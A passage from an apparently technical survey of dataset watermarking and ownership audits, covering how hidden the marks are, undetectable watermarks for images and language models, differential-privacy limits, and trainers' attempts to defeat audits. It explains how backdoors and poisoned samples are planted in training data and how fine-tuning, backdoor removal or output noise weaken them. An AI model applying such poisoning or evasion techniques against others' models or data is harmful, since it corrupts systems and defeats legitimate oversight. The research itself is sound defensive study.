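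The studies also test a narrow range of models. Guo and colleagues' main tests use one network per dataset, and Zhu and colleagues use four, all of older convolutional types. Yuan and colleagues include one transformer. An honest licensee today might well fine-tune a large pre-trained model instead, and marking could then reduce accuracy less. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, UBW-C lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for a network trained from scratch.

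Zhu and colleagues base their definition of harmlessness on what a legitimate user would expect from the altered pictures, and Guo and colleagues object to planting errors in models that dataset users will deploy. But all of these experiments assume that a licensee wants to train a classifier on the labels provided. Someone might instead use the bird archive to count how often people photograph each species. If the archive has 250 real magpies and the owner has relabelled 500 other birds as magpies, the magpie count will be three times too high, even though a classifier trained on the archive might lose only a point of accuracy. The owner could give such users an unmarked copy under contract, but an audit that relies on the marks would then miss any model trained on a leak of that copy.

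## What does it mean for a mark to be hidden, and from whom?

A company that can tell which of the 50,000 bird photographs carry a mark can leave them out and train on the rest. Stealthiness is meant to prevent this. The word covers at least four properties, because different observers look at different things:

| What should not stand out | Who might notice | What could give the mark away | Usual measure |
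|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | A person browsing the archive | A white square in the corner | Largest pixel change, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
| The label or caption | A person comparing it with the picture | A heron labelled "magpie" | Share of samples with a wrong label |
| The marked samples as a group | Software that screens the whole dataset | The same faint pattern in 500 pictures | Accuracy or AUC of a detector |
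| The owner's later queries | The company that runs the service | A hundred pictures with the same square | Seldom measured |

A mark can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a heron picture with unaltered pixels and the label "magpie" looks normal on its own, but someone who also reads the label will notice the error.

### How visible is the change to the picture?

The simplest measure is a cap on the largest change to any pixel. In the twin-sample audit of Huang and colleagues, the cap is 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most common measure is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which depends on the average change. If MSE is the mean squared difference between the marked picture and its original over all pixels, then

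$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}\right)$$

in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Turning the formula round gives the typical error per pixel, $\sqrt{\text{MSE}} = 255 / 10^{\text{PSNR}/20}$. Ren and colleagues set a floor of 22 dB for the marks in DWBench, which allows a typical error of about 20 grey levels out of 255. At 30 dB the error is about 8 levels, and at 40 dB it is 2.5.

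PSNR is a poor guide to what people notice. Suppose the photographers paste a white square of 30 by 30 pixels onto a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000, changing the pixels under it by 150 levels. The square covers 0.09% of the picture, so the typical error is 4.5 levels and the PSNR is 35 dB. If they instead brighten the whole photograph by 20 levels, the PSNR is only 22 dB, yet most viewers would see a slightly brighter photograph. Capping the change to any pixel at 10 levels rules out both changes and guarantees a PSNR of at least 28 dB.

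Researchers designed two other measures to follow human judgement more closely. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two pictures in small windows, and equals 1 if they are identical. *Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained image network and measures the distance between their features, so a lower score means the pictures are more alike. Du and colleagues suggest using LPIPS to limit the distortion from marks that change a picture's colours or style. These marks can be obvious if the owner knows little about colour transformations.

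All four measures need the original picture, which the company usually doesn't have. They also cover only the pixels of one picture at a time, so they can't detect a wrong label or a pattern that repeats across the dataset.

Papers don't always classify these measures as stealthiness. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), which tests marks on models that learn from unlabelled images, counts both the visual quality of the data and the accuracy of the trained models as part of fidelity. A claim of "high fidelity" may therefore mean that the images look good, the models are accurate, or both.

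### Labels and captions

Backdoors that change labels are the easiest marks to find by hand. Du and colleagues warn that a trainer could identify and remove the marked samples because their labels are obviously wrong. Clean-label marks such as Label-Consistent were designed to avoid this problem. A few wrong labels can pass as the honest mistakes found in real datasets, but those mistakes tend to be plausible, such as a crow labelled as a raven. They rarely result in 500 birds of assorted species all being labelled as magpies.

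Captions cause a similar problem for image generators. Several methods add a trigger word to the caption of each marked picture, so that the owner can later prompt the model with that word and look for the planted response. Ren and colleagues write that such triggers help the model memorise the mark but are easy to spot, and they consider the design of an effective and inconspicuous trigger an open problem.

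### How often do researchers test for stealth?

The survey by Du and colleagues has a table of existing methods with a column for stealth testing. The column doesn't apply to 14 of the 24 rows. Nine of the other ten have a tick, and the exception is the first method to mark datasets with a label-changing backdoor. A tick means only that a paper assessed stealthiness in some way, whether by printing a few sample images side by side or by making a serious attempt to find the marks with software. The survey's own experiments report three kinds of accuracy but no measure of stealth.

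Ren and colleagues rate stealthiness as "guaranteed" for 15 of their 25 methods and "not guaranteed" for ten. They also report the average PSNR of each method's marked pictures, and the two columns don't agree:

| Method | Average PSNR | Typical error (grey levels) | Stealthiness guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtWM | 51.1 dB | 0.7 | No |
| Siren | 38.3 dB | 3 | Yes |
| DYTMark | 31.1 dB | 7 | Yes |
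| DVBW | 30.9 dB | 7 | No |
| SleepAgent | 25.0 dB | 14 | Yes |
| GenWM | 23.0 dB | 18 | Yes |
| EnTruth | 9.6 dB | 85 | No |

The rating seems to depend more on the method's design than on any measurement. All 13 methods that use a neural network to create the mark get a "yes", and ten of the 12 other methods get a "no". Some of the disagreements make sense if changes to labels and captions count as well as changes to pixels. DVBW and DYTMark change the pixels by about the same amount, but DVBW also changes the labels. DwtWM barely alters the pictures but puts a trigger in the text. However, AdvWM does the same and is rated "guaranteed".

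Ren and colleagues could not raise EnTruth's PSNR to the 22 dB floor, and it remains far below. They also say that the patterns of many generator marks are noticeable even above the floor, and that a careful trainer could easily remove them. Meeting the floor is therefore a condition for comparing methods fairly, not evidence that a mark is hidden.

### Invisible to people but not to software

A mark that no person can see may still leave a statistical trace. In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could find invisible marks without the key, labelled examples or knowledge of the marking method. They marked 5% of the images in collections of 10,000 and gave their detector a second collection of similar images to treat as unmarked.

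When a collection contained one type of mark, the detector's AUC was above 0.9 for four of the six types on nearly every collection, and between 0.81 and 0.85 for the other two. When several types were mixed, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. One of the harder marks to find changes only the lowest bit of a pixel's value, so the pixel changes by at most one grey level and the PSNR is at least 48 dB. Nobody could see this mark, but the detector reached an AUC of about 0.84.

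Six older tools, including detectors for visible watermarks, unusual images and backdoors, scored between 0.51 and 0.52 on one of these marks, hardly better than guessing. Pan and colleagues then scored 0.97 on the same mark. A paper that had tested the mark with only the older tools could have correctly reported that they didn't find it, but that result would apply only to those tools. A better detector may appear after the owner has published the data and can no longer change it.

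The results don't transfer directly to dataset audits because the marks in the experiment were designed to trace individual images, not to leave a signal in a trained model. The detector also needs clean images that closely resemble the suspect ones, which Pan and colleagues name as its main limitation. A company screening the bird archive would have the same difficulty as an owner whose audit relies on comparison data.

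Marking few samples also helps hide the marks. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 photographs are marked, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 450 marked photographs and 4,950 unmarked ones, so one flagged photograph in 12 is marked. If 5% were marked, as in the experiment, about one in three flagged photographs would be marked.

A mark can also be noticeable across a group of pictures even if each picture is flawless. Gaussian Shading is a mark for image generators, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. It uses a secret key to fix the signs of those numbers. For any single picture, the signs are no different from an ordinary random draw, but they are the same in every picture made with that key. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) found in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that such pictures, when made from one prompt, were so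 alike that people could easily see the similarity.

### Hidden from every efficient observer

Cryptographers ask for more than the failure of known detectors. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a mark undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can tell marked text from the model's ordinary text. Their observer $\mathcal{D}$ is any program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time. It can send any prompts it likes to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model again or the marked version $\text{Wat}_{sk}$ with secret key $sk$. It then outputs 1 or 0. The mark is undetectable if, for every such program,

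$$\left| \Pr\left[\mathcal{D}^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}} = 1\right] - \Pr_{sk}\left[\mathcal{D}^{\text{Model},\,\text{Wat}_{sk}} = 1\right] \right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of $\lambda$. The observer behaves almost identically whether or not the mark is there. Under this definition, the mark also cannot make the text worse in any way that a program could measure efficiently, because that program would then be a successful observer.

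A mark can leave the text's distribution unchanged and still be there for the owner to find, because it replaces the randomness that the model uses anyway. Suppose the model writes in bits, and the next bit should be 1 with probability $p$. Normally the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if $u \le p$. With the mark, $u$ comes from the key instead. It looks random to anyone without the key, so to them the bit is still 1 with probability $p$.

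The owner can recompute every $u$ and check whether the text follows them. Each bit scores $\ln(1/u)$ if it is 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ if it is 0. Text written without the key scores 1 per bit on average, and marked text scores

$$1 + \ln 2 \cdot H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the bit, a measure of its unpredictability that is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. For 100 bits that could equally well have been 0 or 1, marked text scores 169 on average, compared with 100 for other text, with a standard deviation of 10.

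Using the same numbers for every reply would create the kind of repetition that exposes Gaussian Shading. Christ and colleagues therefore let the model write the opening of each reply with true randomness, then combine that opening with the key to produce fresh numbers for the rest. The detector can read the opening from the text. They prove that the mark is undetectable without the key if one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

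The formula also shows that if the model is certain of every word, $H(p)$ is zero and there is nothing to detect. Christ and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any undetectable mark, because changing a reply the model always gives would be noticeable.

Most practical text marks don't meet this standard. The best-known one, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), biases word choice in the way already described for text datasets. The paper describes the mark as invisible to humans but detectable by an algorithm. Because the mark changes how often the model chooses certain words, an observer who can query both the marked and unmarked versions of the model can tell them apart without the key. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that many other existing text marks are also detectable in this sense.

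In their later work on marking datasets, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that a dataset owner doesn't strictly need a mark to be undetectable, but that undetectability would help because a trainer who can't recognise marked documents can't filter them out. It is still unknown whether a model can learn a truly undetectable mark.

### Can a photograph carry an undetectable mark?

Gunn and colleagues mark generated images by keeping the random sizes of the generator's starting numbers and taking their signs from a *pseudorandom code*. The code produces a different string of signs for each picture. The strings look random without the key, but the key holder can recognise one even after some of the signs have changed. To test the mark, the researchers trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance.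 The same classifier learned to perfectly recognise all the other marks they tested.

The bird photographers can't use this method, because a camera made their pictures. Gunn and colleagues point out that a mark added to a finished image can't be undetectable without further assumptions, since anyone who has the original can tell that the two differ. A company that has only the marked version can't make that comparison. But to prove that the company couldn't recognise the mark another way, the photographers would need an exact description of how unmarked bird photographs vary, which nobody has.

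Owners of text come closer, since they can have a language model rewrite their documents. But the definition guarantees only that marked rewrites look like unmarked rewrites by the same model. The rewrites might still look different from the human originals, and a company could become suspicious of an archive of field notes that all read as machine-written.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Gunn and colleagues warn against relying on their mark where undetectability is critical, because they chose parameters outside the range that the proof covers. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) later reported attacks on this type of code that undermine its claimed security at every practical size. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026) examines a newer code at the lengths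 of real chatbot replies, from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. The classifier's 50% result was therefore evidence only about that classifier, much as the older tools' failures on invisible marks were evidence only about those tools.

New schemes can inherit such weaknesses. *Reject and Report* (Asokan, 2026) adds protection against forged marks to the scheme of Gunn and colleagues and proves that this preserves undetectability, but the proof can't make the combined scheme harder to detect than its underlying code.

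### Queries that don't look like an audit

Even when the mark is hidden in the data, an audit can fail if the company recognises its queries. *ComMark* (2025), which marks models rather than datasets, considers a company that uses staff or a classifier to block suspicious queries. It measures how well its queries blend in by comparing them with ordinary pictures using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and ranks second among the methods tested on all three.

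Those measures assess only how each query looks, but a series of queries can be suspicious even if every picture in it looks normal. DVBW and twin-sample audits send pairs of nearly identical photographs, and a domain watermark requires pictures in a visibly odd style. Audits that leave the data unchanged have no mark to hide in the dataset, but they query the service with the owner's published pictures, which a company that trained on them may still have. An owner can make any of these audits less obvious by spreading the queries over time and across several accounts, though this takes more effort.

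### Should the mark be a secret at all?

All of this assumes that the owner wants nobody to know about the mark. But an owner who mainly wants to prevent misuse might do better to announce it, as a shop does with a sign about its cameras. The photographers could state in the licence that the archive contains marks and that they audit commercial bird classifiers. A company that might otherwise have risked using the pictures without permission could then decide to pay for a licence or use other pictures.

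The announcement need not reveal the key or which pictures carry marks. The definition of undetectability already assumes that the observer knows the method and lacks only the key. If a mark meets that standard, announcing it does not help the company find it. Announcing a weaker mark is riskier, because the company then knows that a search is worthwhile.

Owners could also publish the key. Christ and colleagues note that anyone could then detect their mark, while the text would remain just as good for every purpose that doesn't involve the key. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses a secret key to create marks and a public key to detect them. Public detection is useful for labelling AI-generated text, where the aim is for everyone to recognise it. It suits a dataset audit much less well, because the company could use the public key to find the marked samples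 and leave them out.

Honest users also deserve to know that a dataset is marked. Pan and colleagues present their detector as a way to help people make informed decisions about the images they use, and to discourage marking without permission. A researcher who plans to count magpies in the archive needs to know that some of the labels are false, and a hospital might refuse altered scans. A general notice would let such users ask for an unmarked copy.

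Neither DWBench nor DATABench measures deterrence, so the case for announcing marks rests on how companies might plausibly behave. Announcements would also deter less if owners who had marked nothing made them too, unless some owners who announced marks then proved misuse, which may reveal their secret. And some owners can't safely announce anything. In the data-broker scenario of Wang and colleagues, a broker who planned to cheat the contributors could turn down any data that came with a warning.

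## Does the evidence survive data processing, training choices and resistance?

The company in the bird story probably shrinks the photographs to fit its network and crops and recolours them at random before training on them. It may also start from a network that someone else trained, and compress the finished model so that it needs less computing power to run. Any of these steps can weaken a mark, even if nobody at the company knows the mark exists. A company that does know may also try to weaken it on purpose.

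### Robust to what, and at what cost?

A claim that an audit is robust means little until it says which operations the audit withstands, how much accuracy the trainer would give up to use them, and at what false positive rate the audit still works. Let $T$ be a list of operations, $c$ the largest loss of accuracy that the trainer would accept, and $\alpha$ the permitted false positive rate. If $t(M)$ is the model that results when the trainer applies operation $t$ before, during or after training, robustness is the worst true positive rate over the list:

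$$R(T, c, \alpha) = \min_{t \in T,\; \text{loss}(t) \le c} \Pr\left[A(D, t(M), I) = 1\right]$$

The owner must set the threshold so that the audit flags at most a share $\alpha$ of *processed* innocent models, because an operation can change their scores too. If it makes every model react to the white square, the watermark success rate will stay high, but the reaction will no longer be evidence that a model was trained on the owner's dataset.

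The limit $c$ excludes operations that destroy the evidence by destroying the classifier. Shao and colleagues, for example, use a limit of 10%.

Many papers leave out some of these details. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* defines robustness only in terms of fine-tuning. A mark in a network trained on unlabelled images should remain detectable after users fine-tune that network for other tasks. The paper measures this by the size of the remaining signal, not by an error rate.

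It treats fine-tuning as normal use, whereas Du and colleagues list fine-tuning on unmarked data among the adversarial operations. The owner can't see the company's motive, and the same operation does the same damage whatever the motive. But a company that wants to hide something can search for the settings that damage the audit most, instead of choosing those that suit its model. Tests with typical settings are therefore much more informative about ordinary practice than about deliberate resistance.

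### Shrinking and compressing the pictures

Chest X-rays often measure more than 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, but classifiers usually train on much smaller versions. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) tested marks on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays, after shrinking the images to 224 by 224 pixels. With 10% of the images marked, a square-patch backdoor still produced the planted answer on every marked test scan, while a subtle warping of the image did so on only 17%.

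Kulkarni and colleagues' own mark, X-Mark, is a clean-label backdoor. A neural network adds a different faint pattern to each scan, mostly over the chest, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail but leaves broad shading, so they penalise fine detail when they train the network. The watermark success rate was 100% on four convolutional networks. It held steady as images were shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, but fell at 64 by 64 and 32 by 32. Fine-tuning the last layers on unmarked scans hardly changed it.

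Some of this durability probably comes from the X-rays rather than the training. When Kulkarni and colleagues added the mark to scans and sent them to a model that had never trained on marked data, its confidence in the planted label rose by 0.256 on average, slightly more than the 0.25 their test allows. The audit would not have flagged this model, because the p-value was 0.41, but only because 100 scans were too few to establish such a small excess. If the average and the spread stayed the same, about 5,300 scans would bring the p-value below 0.05, and the owner would wrongly accuse a hospital.

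Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the mark resembles features that chest X-ray classifiers learn anyway. That would also explain why the success rate stayed at 100% however much of the network they pruned, even as the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell. A constant success rate is weak evidence of robustness if models trained on unmarked data also react to the mark. The model trained on marked data showed an average rise of 0.84, so an owner could raise the margin to 0.5 and still tell it apart from the one trained on unmarked data.

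Marks for image generators differ just as much in what they survive. Ren and colleagues cropped, rotated, rescaled, blurred and compressed images in tests where every training picture carried a mark. AdvWM's per-sample true positive rate stayed at 97% or more under all five operations. EnTruth's fell from 100% to at most 15%, and to zero after cropping. EnTruth changes the pictures far more than any other method in the benchmark, so a conspicuous mark isn't necessarily durable. Siren's rate was 94% after cropping but only 59% after blurring, so an owner can't infer resistance to one operation from resistance to another.

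### A different network, or a different way of training

An owner often designs a mark using its own network, but the mark works only if the company's network learns it. Most of the five methods that failed on a vision transformer in DWBench used marks designed this way. Ren and colleagues conclude that such marks may not carry over well to a different type of model.

Marking can work on transformers too, however. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Data Taggants*, reliably detected the use of ImageNet in both vision transformers and convolutional networks trained with modern recipes, without lowering the models' accuracy. The owner makes odd images as secret keys and gives each a random label. The owner then subtly changes ordinary training pictures, keeping their labels correct, so that a model trained on them assigns the keys those random labels.

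Because the owner draws the labels at random, the false positive rate is easy to calculate. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that wasn't trained on the marked data has a one in 1,000 chance of matching any one key. With ten keys, it would match two or more about once in 22,000 draws. DWBench does not include this method, and its main tests use much smaller images, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an owner should test a mark on the types of network that companies use.

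Audits that leave the data unchanged have a different weakness, because they depend on the model fitting its training samples more closely than new ones. Many ordinary training practices are meant to prevent this, such as *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In *Is EMA Robust?*, Alag, Huang and Li (2023) examined an audit that combines several membership-inference scores. On large datasets, dropout and pruning made it miss data that the model had been trained on. A company can have good reasons to use both methods even if it knows nothing about dataset audits.

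### Private training in practice

*Differentially private training* limits how much the model can learn from any one sample. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each sample's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Hospitals and other trainers with sensitive data may use it to protect the people in the data, but it also tends to hide the traces auditors look for.

Du and colleagues combined it with four kinds of data augmentation: flipping, cropping, blanking out patches and adding noise. They used two networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, and marked 10% of the data, or about 5,000 images in each CIFAR collection. They report that the accuracy of intrusive audits fell by at most 5.6 points. The classifiers' accuracy at their own task fell far more. With a label-changing backdoor on CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 83%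 to 51%, while the audit's fell from 97% to 92%.

The 5.6-point figure is slightly too low, since the paper's table shows a fall of 7.4 points for a mark that shifts the colours of CIFAR-100 pictures. Several results are also identical to two decimal places for different networks and datasets, which suggests copying errors. Even so, the overall results clearly show that this amount of noise ruined the classifiers before it hid the marks.

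These accuracy figures don't separate missed detections from false accusations. If the test set contains equal numbers of models that were and weren't trained on the dataset, an audit that is right 92% of the time might falsely accuse anywhere from almost none to 16% of innocent companies.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy also puts a mathematical ceiling on what any audit can detect. Training is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one sample, and any set $S$ of possible models,

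$$\Pr[\text{Train}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{Train}(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the model would not depend on the data at all. Let $S$ be the set of models that an audit flags as trained on a certain photograph. If $D$ contains the photograph and $D'$ is the same dataset without it, the audit's true positive rate is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false positive rate. This bound holds for every audit, including one that inspects the model's weights, because the definition covers every set $S$.

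Now suppose the evidence rests on $k$ samples, meaning that the training sets of the guilty and the innocent model differ in those $k$ samples and nothing else. Start from the innocent training set $D_0$ and add the samples one at a time, up to $D_k$. Each addition can multiply the probability of an accusation by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[\text{Train}(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{Train}(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{Train}(D_0) \in S] = e^{k\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

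The general form of this rule, which *Analytic Theory to Differential Privacy* (2017) states for any private procedure, is known as *group privacy*. For $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7 for one sample and about 22,000 for ten:

| False positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate, $k = 1$ | Highest possible true positive rate, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | no useful limit |
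| 0.1% | 0.27% | no useful limit |
| 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 2.2% |

An audit of a single photograph is therefore nearly hopeless against a model with this much privacy. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the same limit as a degree of belief. If the probability that the company used the photograph is 50% before the audit, no result can raise it above $1/(1 + e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. For ten photographs that the company used either all together or not at all, $10\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ and the limit rises to 99.995%.

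The ceiling disappears quickly because the factor grows exponentially with the number of samples. At a false positive rate of 5%, it constrains the audit only while $k\varepsilon$ is below about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. For 5,000 marked pictures, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0006. The guarantee protects individual samples, and a whole-dataset audit doesn't have to detect any particular one. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) likewise argues that ordinary differential privacy noticeably protects only small groups of people, and only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to severely reduce the usefulness of the results.

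A high ceiling doesn't mean that an audit will reach it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a more gradual picture of how evidence can build up. It describes the strength of privacy by a number $\mu$. Detecting one sample is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are $\mu$ apart, and for $k$ samples the distance can grow to $k\mu$. The true positive rate is then at most

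$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + k\mu\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.1$ and a false positive rate of 5%, the limit is 6% for one sample, 26% for ten and over 99.9% for 50. An audit can come close to it only if the samples all push the model the same way. Backdoor watermarks do roughly that, since every marked picture teaches the same link between a pattern and a label. This is probably why they held up well in the private-training tests of Du and colleagues.

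The simple factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ applies to *pure* differential privacy. DP-SGD usually gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a second parameter $\delta$ that allows a small extra probability. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the limit for one sample as $e^\varepsilon \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$. For $k$ samples, the group-privacy rule in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) leads to

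$$\text{TPR} \le e^{k\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and ten samples, the second term is about 13%. It raises the limit in the last row of the table from 2.2% to about 15%.

How much the guarantee restricts an owner's audit depends on what the trainer counts as one sample. If the photographers put the same canary on 200 web pages and the company counts each page separately, $k$ is 200 and the guarantee barely restricts the audit. If the company instead treats everything from one website as a single sample, the factor for the whole archive is only $e^\varepsilon$. A company that did this with a small $\varepsilon$ could train on all 50,000 photographs, and no audit could reliably detect it. But the model would have learned very little that was specific to the archive, so the photographers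 would also have less reason to object.

### When the trainer resists

Shao and colleagues tested nine audit methods against trainers who tried to hide their use of a dataset, and none held up against every kind of resistance.

Du and colleagues tested three operations that they class as adversarial: fine-tuning on unmarked data, applying a backdoor-removal tool, and adding random noise to the model's outputs. The table gives the range of audit accuracy across their six combinations of dataset and network, with private training for comparison. Chance is 50%. Without interference, accuracy was at least 73% for every kind of mark.

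| Kind of mark | Augmentation and private training | Fine-tuning | Backdoor removal | Noise in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor, labels changed | 90–96% | 86–93% | 84–90% | 88–97% |
| Targeted backdoor, clean-label | 68–86% | 67–77% | 67–74% | 49–76% |
| Untargeted backdoor, labels changed | 80–86% | 78–83% | 73–81% | 76–83% |
| Untargeted backdoor, clean-label | 75–83% | 77–83% | 69–78% | 73–79% |
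| Radioactive mark | 89–94% | 87–93% | 90–94% | 88–93% |
| Shifted colours | 86–93% | 79–86% | 80–88% | 84–90% |

Targeted clean-label backdoors did worst. With noise in the outputs, their audit accuracy was between 49% and 56% in 11 of 12 cases, hardly better than chance, and 76% in the twelfth. For the trainer's classifiers with targeted backdoors of either kind, the noise left their classification accuracy almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by about 10 to 13 points on PubFig.

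Fine-tuning can improve a marked model while weakening the evidence. The colour-shifting mark had reduced one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 64%. Fine-tuning raised it to 82% and lowered the audit's accuracy from 95% to 79%. When a mark harms the model, even an honest company has a reason to fine-tune.

Ren and colleagues also changed the models' outputs, but measured the per-sample true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. They tested mild noise, strong noise and returning only a label, which is often an ordinary product decision.

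| Method | Unchanged outputs | Labels only | Mild noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | 93.7% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 85.6% |
| DYTMark | 91.7% | 91.5% | 92.9% | 82.8% |
| UBWP | 90.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 68.4% |
| WANet | 84.8% | 85.9% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| SleepAgent | 72.5% | 62.7% | 75.3% | 69.3% |
| RadioActive | 22.9% | 14.1% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| ImgDup | 8.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Strong noise weakened all seven, but it also noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy, so a company that depends on its service would probably not add that much noise. Mild noise had little effect on most of them. WANet's apparent improvement shows how much these figures can vary by chance.

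DYTMark and SleepAgent are also clean-label backdoors, and their results did not fall to near chance. Correct labels are therefore not a fatal weakness in themselves, and the near-chance results of Du and colleagues reflect the particular marks and noise they tested. Their clean-label marks may have shifted the model's confidence so slightly that even a little noise could hide the shift.

Pooling evidence helps against noise too. If the noise is independent from one answer to the next, averaging over 100 pairs of pictures makes the noise ten times smaller without changing the effect of the mark. Pooling doesn't help against interference that shifts all the answers in the same direction.

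### Marks with a certificate

A mark that survives a list of tests may still fail the next one. *CertDW* (2025) replaces some of these tests with a proof. It addresses the possibility that a service changes the owner's pictures before passing them to the model, for example by compressing every upload to save space or by altering pictures that look like part of an audit. Most audits implicitly assume that this doesn't happen.

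In this method, the owner trains 100 models on unmarked data and measures how stable their predictions are when random noise is added to the pictures. The owner then measures how consistently the suspect model gives the planted answer to noisy copies of marked pictures. If this value is higher than a large enough share of the 100 values from the unmarked-data models, the owner concludes that the company used the dataset.

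Noise makes a proof possible because of a general property of Gaussian noise. Suppose a model gives the planted answer to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of a picture, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. If the service first changes the picture by some amount $\Delta$, the share $q$ that still get the planted answer satisfies

$$q \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

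where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The inequality holds for any classifier and any change of that size, including changes that nobody has thought of yet.

For example, if $p$ is 98% and the audit needs at least 70%, the verdict is safe as long as $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is below $1.53\sigma$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels would guarantee the verdict against any change that averages less than about 1.8 levels per value. The owner could increase $\sigma$ to cover larger changes, but more noise makes it harder for the model to recognise the mark, which lowers $p$.

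*CertDW*'s guarantee covers only bounded pixel changes to the owner's queries. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed the bound, because it changes many pixel values by large amounts. The guarantee does not cover noise in the model's answers or anything the company does during training. It also depends on how well the suspect model learned the mark. If fine-tuning lowered $p$ from 98% to 75%, the safe distance in the example would shrink to a tenth of its size.

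The certificate covers detection but not false accusations. In the experiments, the false positive rate reached 6% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Comparing the suspect model with 100 unmarked models limits false accusations only if an innocent company's model behaves like those 100, and the owner has to choose the architecture and training data for the 100 without knowing what the company used.

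## What does an audit cost in data, computing and queries?

CertDW requires a dataset owner to train 100 models before testing any suspect model. Shao and colleagues define an efficient audit as one that adds as little time as possible, which would count the hours spent training those models. Their definition leaves out the price of the queries and the samples the owner alters or never publishes. It also doesn't distinguish time spent before release from time spent after it. An owner can still rent more computers years after release, but can't mark pictures that people have already downloaded.

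| Cost | When the owner pays it | Can the owner add more after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the mark | Before release | No |
| Altering samples | Before release | No |
| Keeping comparison samples unpublished | Before release | Only by collecting new ones, which may not match |
| Training extra models | Before release for some marks, during the audit for other methods | Only for the audit |
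| Querying the suspect model | During the audit | Yes, within the service's limits |

Shao and colleagues plot the trainer's running times. On one graphics card, attacks that alter a finished model's inputs or answers added almost no time. Attacks during training took between 1.5 and 13.6 times as long as the normal process, and training on synthetic copies of the data took about 65 times as long.

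### Making the mark

Fixed patterns are the marks that take the least computing to create. A script can paste a white square onto 500 photographs in seconds, without any model. Five of the ten classifier methods that Ren and colleagues tested work roughly like this, including DVBW, which gave the strongest signal at low marking rates. The other five use a neural network to create the mark. The extra computing mostly helps keep labels correct or make the changes fainter, and it often doesn't improve detection.

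The computing needed to mark a dataset depends on whether the owner has to train a network or can download one. For radioactive marks and the clean-label backdoor UBW-C, the owner first trains a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the model that a company might build. For the twin-sample audit, Huang and colleagues used a network that anyone can download. Replacing it with either of two others made little difference, and the audit still worked without one.

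### Training models for comparison

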